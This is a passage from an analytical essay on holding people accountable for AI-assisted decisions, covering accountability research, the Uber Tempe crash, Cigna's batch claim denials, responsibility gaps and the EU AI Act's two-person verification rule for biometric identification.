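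There are exceptions. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, outcome accountability reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to judge a whole pattern. In another, people who were accountable for their accuracy were less likely to apply a formula the experimenters gave them, and looked for something better. Similarly, a loan officer who will answer for defaults might overrule the AI's recommendation. This helps only if her judgement is better than the system's in the cases where she overrules it.

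Patil and colleagues also doubt that process accountability's laboratory advantage carries over to organisations. Participants under process accountability usually did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think about what they could defend, whereas those under outcome accountability often knew the standard. The comparison may therefore have measured the effect of not knowing the standard as well as that of process accountability. In a firm with a familiar checklist, employees can meet the requirement by completing it, even if the checklist is poor.

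Outcome accountability can also fail, because people can improve their measured results without making better decisions. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Similarly, loan officers judged by their defaults could pass difficult applications to colleagues.

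Accountability may also change which errors people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled analysts who look for countries developing nuclear weapons. All three make mistakes, because some evidence fits an innocent country as well as a guilty one. An analyst who fears missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms. Similarly, a guard who answers only for wrongful ejections could avoid them by approaching hardly anyone. The student flying experiments do not capture this problem well, because their instruments were always right and a careful check settled the matter. A guard may still struggle to tell two similar faces apart, however carefully he or she looks.

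### Which conditions a legal owner meets

A senior manager at a British bank clearly meets the condition about timing when she first approves an AI system, because her responsibilities are in writing before she decides. Tetlock's condition that people should not be defending past actions is harder to meet a year later, when questioning the system means questioning her own approval. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that accountability can make people more defensive and more committed to a failing course of action. A new manager who inherits the system might judge it more freely.

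She partly meets the condition about process. The test of reasonable steps concerns her conduct, but a regulator is most likely to examine that conduct after something has gone wrong, so she may feel that she is answering for the outcome.

The condition about the audience is the hardest to meet because, as Wilkins observes, people in real organisations usually know whom they answer to. A senior manager will know what her chief executive thinks of a delayed launch, but she may know less about how a regulator would judge her system. She can learn more from examples of good practice, which are fairer to her and may improve her controls, but they also make it easier to copy the approved answer without looking for unlisted faults. Regulators could still publish what they expect of testing and monitoring while leaving her unsure which weaknesses in her own system they would ask about.

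### From the person checking to the executive

In the studies of pilots and students, the people held accountable did the work themselves and could respond by checking another gauge. The head of lending never sees most applications, so she can reduce errors in them only by changing how loan officers work. No experiment described here tested whether accountability at the top of an organisation makes people at the bottom check more carefully.

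The pressure of accountability could change as it passes down an organisation. Tetlock and Mellers describe a chain in which agency heads hold managers accountable for failing to check errors and managers hold analysts accountable for making them. The executive may have to justify her process while her officers answer for approvals per hour. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets move people from scrutinising AI output towards routinely accepting it. The executive controls many of those conditions, so her accountability could help if it led her to relax the targets or hire more staff, but it could also lead her to require an extra signature that takes two seconds to give.

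She could try to reproduce the favourable conditions for the people who do the checking. Suppose an officer decides 200 applications a week and knows that a reviewer will pick five at random and ask how she reached them. Each application has only a 2.5% chance of being picked, but the officer doesn't know which ones will be, so she has some reason to check them all. The reviewer should not reveal beforehand whether he favours approval or rejection, and should draw from cases where the officer agreed with the AI as well as cases where she overruled it. Questioning only the overrulings would give her another reason to agree with the AI.

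Nobody knows how long such an arrangement would keep working. Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments are short and that it is unclear whether people need regular reminders. A student may stay alert through a 16-minute game because she expects an interview afterward, but a loan officer would have to stay alert for years. After a hundred uneventful reviews, the loan officer would probably also know which answers satisfy the reviewer.

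## Where a single accountable owner fails

Even an owner who wants to check carefully may lack the control, the time or the knowledge to do so. Agreeing with the AI may also protect her better than correcting it.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can take the blame for an accident even though she had little control over the automated system involved. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

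One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported a human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

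Official rules can also leave the human operator with all the blame. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish also applies the idea to a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the last six seconds as follows.

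| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg, but the software never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second |
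| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and its records show that her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were watching their instruments, which gave misleading readings.

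But Vasquez had no control over the decisions that made her inattention so dangerous. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, although later tests suggest it would have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Uber's software delayed hard braking in case of a false alarm, and it did not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, for instance from a vehicle to a bicycle, it did not use her earlier positions.

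In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. That employee had mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, but the NTSB thought a second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. Uber put a second person back in the cars after the crash.

Vasquez was already accountable for watching the road. Uber's policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone at the wheel, and a camera in the car filmed her. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, so drivers had little chance of being caught and the threat of dismissal was weak. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had also completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. People who monitor a system that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB notes that this gets worse as the system improves.

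Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local office had worked with Uber before. She wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In the legal commentary *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" and notes that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

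The accident investigation spread the blame more widely. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this ranking surprising because the NTSB accepts that people are very poor at such monitoring. But the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The moral crumple zone therefore describes the prosecution better than it describes the investigators' findings.

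Defenders of single ownership can reply that Arizona punished the wrong owner. Under a regime like the one for British bankers, regulators would look for the executive who approved the braking design and the removal of the second employee, and ask whether that person had taken reasonable steps. This is a good answer to the charge of blame without control, because it holds someone responsible who had the authority to change the system. The failure comes from naming whoever was closest to the accident, which an organisation can avoid while still having one owner.

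Authority would not have helped with the monitoring, though. An executive is not in the car, so someone else still has to watch the road for hours while almost nothing goes wrong. If the company calls that person the last line of defence, she will remain the easiest person to blame.

### Too many decisions for one person

Suppose a manager must approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each one. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check only 96 a day, and checking all 400 would take more than four people.

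The owner could spend more time on some recommendations than on others. Giving five minutes each to the 60 that seem riskiest would take five hours and leave about 32 seconds for each of the other 340. This is sensible if most of the errors are among the 60, but it works badly if the AI system makes its worst mistakes in cases that look routine, because she would skim those.

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors approve rejections much faster than that, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). Its PxDx system flagged claims where the procedure did not match the patient's diagnosis under Cigna's rules. Doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending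 an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the manager would finish her 400 approvals in eight minutes.

Debby Day, a doctor who had worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). She had been catching mistakes in files that nurses prepared. In one, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and the insurer would almost certainly have refused to pay. Day was correcting people rather than an AI system, but pressure to work fast discourages checking in either case.

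Patients have sued Cigna in California over PxDx, accusing the company of rejecting claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal employee benefits law.

The case has shrunk since the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which had six named plaintiffs. In March 2025 the judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to challenge PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A fourth dropped out on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs and a class of patients the court has not certified.

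Twelve days later, another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the parties would share witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. The parties were still gathering evidence, and the court had not decided whether the doctors' reviews were lawful. Potter (2026), a critic of health insurers, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that a separate lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm, which began in November 2023, has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

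Signing off on cases in bulk is sometimes defensible. If an insurance policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file may have nothing to add. The owner could let software handle such cases, check a random sample and save her time for cases that need judgement. But then the company should admit that the software decides and make someone answer for its rules and error rate, because a doctor's signature on each rejection suggests that a doctor considered the case.

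The organisation could fix this failure by paying for more review time, either by hiring reviewers or by sending each of them fewer cases. Having one owner per decision does not cause the shortage of time. Requiring two people to check every case would double the work, so 400 five-minute checks would need more than eight people instead of more than four. But one person cannot examine every decision of a large system, and above a certain volume she can only own the system and rely on others for individual cases.

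Some decisions allow very little time regardless of staffing. In the Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. Better displays and training might have helped them use the ten seconds, but extra staff would not have given them more time.

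### A model the owner cannot inspect

Most people who answer for an AI system did not build it. A bank may buy its credit model from a supplier, who may have adapted a third company's model. If the bank then misjudges people with irregular incomes, the cause could be the original training data, the supplier's changes or the way the bank uses the model. The head of lending may be unable to find out which.

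Fault can be hard to locate even in conventional software. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly entered an incorrect series of commands, the machine could deliver radiation while the display showed that it had not. The technician might then give another dose, with no way of knowing about the first except from patients who felt pain.

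Elish treats the Therac-25 as an exception to the moral crumple zone, because people blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. By the time the news covered the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. The fault was harder to trace to individuals. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, used the case in 1996 to illustrate the problem of many hands, since everyone from programmers to executives had contributed to the machine.

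The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it can be unfair to blame either the manufacturer or the operator for what a learning machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she could have foreseen it and had some control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine determines how it behaves and so answers for its defects, while the operator answers for misusing it. A learning machine can change its own behaviour after it is in use, so the manufacturer and the operator may both be unable to predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will leave some harms with nobody to blame.

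If the bank's model does not learn after its release, the supplier does determine its behaviour. But Matthias's point about foresight could still apply, because the supplier may be unable to predict how a complex model will treat an unusual applicant.

The main rebuttal is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the specific harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground does not know which child it will bite, but is to blame if it bites one. A head of lending who approves a model without testing it on people with irregular incomes is responsible for the bad loans that follow, even though she could not have predicted which borrowers would be involved. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), adds that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices about who must answer for a technology, not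 on the technology's complexity.

This rebuttal deals well with careless owners. It is less convincing when the supplier and the bank both tested the model thoroughly and the model still harms one customer in 10,000. The law could make the bank compensate that customer anyway, but owing compensation is different from being to blame, and it is hard to see what the head of lending did wrong.

Htin reaches a similar difficulty through the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the formula, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a doctor can verify an AI diagnosis for $20, and that without this check one diagnosis in 100 would cause a loss of $10,000. P × L is then $100, so skipping the check is negligent. But if the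 hospital bought the system because it detects tumours from patterns that doctors cannot see, no amount of effort would let the doctor verify the output by eye. B is then effectively infinite, and the formula gives no reason to blame her.

Htin would therefore give developers more of the responsibility. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The organisation using the system would have to design the reviewer's job so that a person can do it, for example by displaying when the model is uncertain and training staff on its failures.

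Better information would solve part of the problem. A hospital can compare the system's past diagnoses with later biopsies, and a bank can insist on running its own tests before it buys a model. Both can measure how often the model is wrong without understanding its internal workings. But an error rate does not show which outputs are wrong, and a second reviewer could not see inside the model either. The weakness specific to single ownership is that the supplier may treat the named owner as the only person accountable. Legal duties on the supplier can prevent that without removing the owner.

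### Following the AI for self-protection

An owner who fears blame may follow the AI because its answer seems easier to defend, as the experiments on house prices suggested. Whether following it protects her depends on how other people judge her afterwards.

Two experiments asked members of the public to judge doctors as a jury might. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment, and gave standard treatment instead, got no similar benefit. Doctors were therefore safest from liability when they followed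 AI advice that agreed with normal practice.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who misses a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Participants did not side with the radiologist significantly more often when the AI made the same mistake than when there was no AI. Most of the effect came from extra blame for disagreeing with an AI that was right.

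These two percentages give a rough idea of how strongly fear of blame could distort a decision. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the AI and believes she is right with probability *p*. If she overrules it, her risk of blame is (1 − *p*) × 0.73. If she follows it, her risk is *p* × 0.50. The two risks are equal when *p* is about 0.59, so if she cared only about avoiding blame, she would overrule the AI only when she was at least 59% sure. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, overruling it whenever she was more than 50% sure would be better for her patients.

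The true distortion could be smaller or larger. The 50% figure is for a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI, and jurors might be harsher towards one who had noticed the problem and deferred to the AI anyway. The calculation also assumes that every mistake comes to light. A bank that wrongly rejects a loan application will rarely learn that the applicant would have repaid, so a loan officer can follow a wrong recommendation to reject at little risk to herself.

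In some fields, people can be held responsible even when they follow the machine. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Htin describes social workers who face blame for ignoring the data if they overrule a risk-scoring algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing the algorithm's bias if they follow it and it discriminates. A social worker who expects blame either way may choose whichever option takes less work.

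Besides fearing blame, people may defer because they feel less responsible. Cummings argues that a computer interface can produce this feeling by acting as a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. She recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, since people who share a task tend to leave the effort to others. This supports having a single owner. But she also thinks the computer is likely to become another member of the group, to which people can shift responsibility. If so, an owner who works alone with an AI system may behave as if they were sharing the decision.

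Defenders' best reply is that organisations can use process accountability and ask an owner to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's recommendation. This would probably help inside a company, but the company cannot promise that a jury or newspaper will judge her the same way.

More time would do little for an owner who mainly worries about how disagreeing with the AI will look, and more authority to overrule it does not help if she is afraid to use that authority. Knowing where the model tends to fail would help more, because she could cite that evidence in her defence. People who share responsibility for a decision also have some reason to protect themselves, but a lone owner who overrules the AI has nobody to back her up. Her decision would be much easier to defend if a colleague had separately reached the same conclusion.

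## How a legal duty of double verification works

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires double verification for remote biometric identification. When such a system matches somebody to a record, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this rule, as the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

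According to *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. Courts use recitals, which form the preamble to an EU law, to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's examples include a broadcaster searching its archive for a politician's face and a stadium comparing CCTV footage with a database after a fight. The place need not be public, so a search for a suspected burglar filmed on private property also counts.

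The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with your face, because you take an active part. The Commission also excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned supporters, because visitors must step in front of it to get in. A supermarket camera that scans everyone who enters probably falls under the rule, since customers do nothing to take part. If the supermarket installed a gate and made each customer face the camera, the rule might no longer apply. Staff could still turn away a wrongly matched customer, although the frontal photographs should produce fewer wrong matches.

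Being on the list does not make a use legal, and data protection law may forbid a shop from scanning its customers at all. The Act also doesn't apply to British shops that use Facewatch in Britain.

Providers can also avoid the two-person rule if their system is not high-risk, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the provider makes this assessment itself before launch. The provider of a shop watchlist would struggle to argue this, given what happens to people who are wrongly matched, but the provider of an archive search tool might succeed.

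### What the two people must do

Both people must check the identification and confirm it. If either refuses, no one may act on it. An algorithm cannot take the place of either person, so a vendor that runs two algorithms still needs two people.

The Act does not define "separately". On a weak reading, each person only has to record their own answer, even if the second can see what the first decided. On a stronger reading, the two checks must be independent, with neither person knowing the other's conclusion. Recital 73 gives some support to the weak reading, because it warns against unnecessary burden or delay and suggests that automatic log entries for the two verifications could be sufficient. The purpose of the rule supports the stronger reading, since a second person who copies the first gives the customer little extra protection. Hiding the AI output as well seems to go beyond what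 the text requires, because the system's identification is what the two people have to verify.

The two people must both finish their checks before anyone acts on the match, but neither the article nor the recital requires them to work at the same time or in the same place. According to the recital, they may belong to different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

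This makes the rule easier to follow, but it can also weaken it. Facewatch already has a human reviewer who looks at matches before an alert goes to the shop. If the Act applied, that reviewer could perhaps be the first person and a guard the second. But the reviewer compares a camera image with a watchlist photograph, whereas the guard has to compare the photograph with a customer in the aisle. The first check therefore can't stop the guard from walking up to the wrong customer, as happened to Warren Rajah.

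Working in sequence can also make the second review less independent. Suppose a system produces 100 matches a day and the first reviewer rejects 20 of them. The second reviewer needs to check only the other 80, because one rejection is enough to rule out a match. But she then knows that her colleague approved every match she sees. To hide this, the shop would have to send her some or all of the rejected matches too, which would mean as many as 20 extra reviews a day that cannot change the outcome.

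The ban on acting clearly covers stopping a customer or asking him to leave, and the words "no action or decision" seem to include calling the police or following him around the shop. Staff must still be able to look at him to verify the match. They can also act on other evidence, such as seeing him put a bottle inside his coat, without verifying the match first.

### Competence, training and authority

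Each of the two people needs "the necessary competence, training and authority". The article sets no exam or minimum hours of training, so what is necessary depends on the task. Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, as the mistakes of the 801 untrained reviewers showed. A shop that picks whoever is on shift may therefore not meet the competence requirement.

In July 2026, the EU softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The training requirement in Article 14(5) therefore matters more, because people who verify a match must still have the necessary training.

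Authority means being able to reject a match and have the rejection stand. A trainee who cannot contradict the store manager doesn't have it, even if the software has a "reject" button. If she and the manager are the two verifiers, the shop records two confirmations, but arguably only one meets the legal standard.

### Who has to do what

The provider has the first duty, which is to build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For remote biometric identification, these measures must ensure that the deployer doesn't act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

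A provider could write software that withholds an alert until two employees have approved it from their own accounts. Alternatively, it could put an instruction in the manual and leave the shop to organise the checks. The check is harder to forget when it is built into the software, but the software cannot detect whether one guard is using a colleague's password.

The deployer must then follow the system's instructions. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists this among the deployer's tasks, along with carrying out the oversight measures and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. A shop that ignores the instruction to have two people verify results therefore breaches its own duty and cannot put all the blame on the vendor.

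According to ai-act-law.eu, Article 12(3) also requires these systems to log the identity of the people who verified each result, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and when each period of use began and ended. The logs do not have to include how long each person looked at the faces. Unless the provider logs more than the law requires, an inspector may be unable to tell whether the two people compared the faces carefully or just clicked through.

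For other high-risk systems, Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not require a second person, and nobody has to approve each output, because Article 14 only requires that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse one. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications could comply with a single competent overseer who steps in when something looks wrong. With remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

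As for who answers when both people confirm a wrong match, non-binding guidance from the Spanish AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) places final responsibility for a system's actions on the people responsible for it at the provider and the deployer. An innocent customer would still have to find out who those people are. A supermarket could solve that by also naming a manager as the accountable owner, which Article 14(5) doesn't prevent.

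### The exemption for police and border authorities

Systems for policing, border control, migration and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement if EU or national law treats that requirement as disproportionate. A police force therefore needs such a law to be exempt, and a staff shortage is not enough. The same match could require two officers in one member state but not in its neighbour.

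A shop cannot use the exemption to catch thieves. The Act defines law enforcement as work done by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, and a guard protecting his employer's stock does not normally work for such an authority or act on its behalf.

Where the exemption applies, the force follows the ordinary rule, which does not require anyone to confirm each match before officers act on it. The Act separately restricts police use of face recognition, but the specific protection of Article 14(5) no longer applies.

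Recital 73 justifies the exemption only by "the specificities" of these areas. The obvious argument for it is speed. An officer alone at a railway station may get a match for a man suspected of abducting a child, and the man may board a train before a second officer can check the match. Another argument is staffing. If a border authority gets 300 matches in a day and each takes two minutes to verify, checking them all once takes ten hours of work and checking them twice takes twenty.

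The case against exempting some authorities from the rule is that their mistakes can do the most harm. A wrong match in a shop may lead to someone being embarrassed and asked to leave, but a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest, and one by an immigration authority to detention. The need for speed is also a weaker reason for an exemption than it looks, because the second reviewer can work elsewhere. A colleague in a control room could compare two photographs while the officer keeps the person in sight. If a border authority has too many matches to check, many of them may be false, in which case it should tighten the system's settings before it drops the second reviewer.

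Emergencies justify a narrow exemption better than a general one. A legislature could, for example, let one officer act alone when waiting would endanger someone's life, and require a second verification immediately afterwards. But Article 14(5) does not limit its exemption to emergencies, and it gives no criteria for deciding when two verifications are disproportionate.

### When the rule starts to apply

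None of this is in force yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

The same regulation clarified what happens to systems already in use by then.

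| Remote biometric identification system | When Article 14(5) applies |
|---|---|
| New type, first sold or used in the EU from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Older type, design not significantly changed, private users | Not at all |
| Older type, design significantly changed after that date | From the change |
| Older type intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Whether the duty applies depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market, and later units of the same design are treated the same way. A vendor that lawfully sells one system in November 2027 could therefore supply the same model to hundreds of shops in 2029, and none of those shops would need a second reviewer.

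The size of this gap depends on what counts as a significant change. Face recognition vendors regularly improve their matching algorithms, so if a new algorithm counts, most older systems will come under the rule within a few years. The gap could last much longer if vendors can treat a new algorithm as routine maintenance. However, a strict interpretation might lead a vendor to keep selling an old, less accurate algorithm to spare its customers the expense of double verification.

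### The missing standard

Companies are also waiting for a harmonised standard, which translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. If the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects for which standards are still being developed.

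Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards for the AI Act. In October 2025 they took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including setting up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The Spanish guidance of December 2025 still referred to a draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards institute, published in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public could comment on it until 7 October. Before providers can rely on it, CEN and CENELEC have to adopt a final version and the EU has to publish the reference.

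The draft's chapter on remote biometric identification includes headings on the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, the competency of reviewers and "reviewer independence mechanisms". The last heading suggests that the drafters favour the stronger reading of "separately". If the final version requires hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, providers that want the legal presumption will have to do so.

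Organizations could still comply with a standard only on paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that two trained people have accounts and that the software has a reject button. An experiment would measure whether those people catch errors. For instance, a supermarket could add 50 known false matches to the reviewers' normal work over a month and count how many were approved by both reviewers.

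Experiments like this are much more informative, but they cost money and need people who know how to run them. Langer and colleagues also point out that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test when the software or staff change. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

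### Does the rule address the causes of automation bias?

For most high-risk systems, the Act deals with automation bias by asking for awareness of it, and Laux and Ruschemeier object that this does not address the causes. Psychologists attribute the bias partly to tiredness, and a guard at the end of a ten-hour shift is still tired after reading a warning about it. Other causes they identify include workload, the difficulty of the task, the design of the screen and the people around the reviewer.

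The two lawyers see a considerable risk that providers will treat sending a notice as enough to meet the duty. They prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because the article demands that people can oversee the system "effectively". They also think it plausible that deployers share the duty, since deployers control workload and training. Awareness may still be of some use. In Skitka's flying experiment, students who had learned about commission errors made fewer of them, and a wrongly confirmed match is a commission error.

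A duty to create awareness is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision rarely proves that bias caused it. A court would probably have to rely on psychologists, who might look at what the overseers had learned about the bias or at time stamps that suggest inattention.

Laux and Ruschemeier do not apply their analysis to Article 14(5), but that provision avoids this second problem because it requires an act that an inspector can check in the log. If the log contains one name where there should be two, the required confirmation is missing, regardless of whether the match was right or what the reviewer was thinking.

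The first problem remains because two guards can be just as tired and rushed as one, and the article doesn't limit how many matches they review or how fast. Its competence and training requirements address some causes of the bias, and its authority requirement may help a junior employee disagree. But adding a colleague also changes the social environment, which the psychologists list as one of the causes. A reviewer might check more carefully because someone else will see her answer, or less carefully because she expects someone else to catch her mistakes.

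Data protection law might offer a remedy when both people approve a system's output without checking it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can meet the AI Act's ordinary oversight rules and still be making automated decisions. The same reasoning could apply to two guards who confirm whatever the system shows them. For Article 22 to apply, a customer would also have to show that being thrown out of a shop affected him seriously enough.

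Laux and Ruschemeier also observe that the Act seems to treat wrongly rejecting an AI's output as less serious than wrongly following it. Article 14(5) takes this preference further by letting either person block a match. That makes sense in a supermarket, where missing a thief means losing some stock but ejecting an innocent customer humiliates him. It would make much less sense for a system that detects tumours, because requiring two doctors to agree before anyone investigates would leave more tumours untreated.

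They proposed that the harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best method, but they expected little support in Europe for requiring anything so expensive. The draft standard nevertheless has a heading on testing for automation bias and another on overload, so the final version may deal with some causes that the Act leaves out. It can only partly address them, because harmonised standards are mainly for providers. A vendor can test in a laboratory whether its screen encourages people to click too quickly, but the supermarket decides how many alerts each guard reviews in a shift.

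## When a second reviewer reduces errors

Two careful guards can still approve the same wrong match. How much the second guard reduces errors depends on how often each guard alone approves a wrong match and how often both do so for the same customer.

Assume for simplicity that two reviewers have the same chance, *p*, of approving a wrong output. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve it is *p*². With *p* = 0.40, that is 0.16.

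Usually their mistakes overlap more than this. The error correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures the extra overlap. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when both reviewers always pass the same wrong outputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers that follows from the definition of a correlation. Score each reviewer 1 if she passes a wrong output and 0 if she rejects it. Her average score is *p*, and the variance of her score is *p*(1 − *p*). The two scores multiply to 1 only when both reviewers pass the output, so the average of this product is the chance that both do. Call that chance *B*. The covariance of the scores is *B* − *p*², and dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*) gives ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

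*B* = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The same formula can be written as *p* × [*p* + ρ(1 − *p*)], where the bracketed term is the chance that the second reviewer passes a wrong output that the first has passed. If *p* is 0.40 and ρ is 0.5, that chance is 0.70, so a second reviewer who would catch 60% of wrong outputs on her own catches only 30% of those the first reviewer passes.

### A worked comparison

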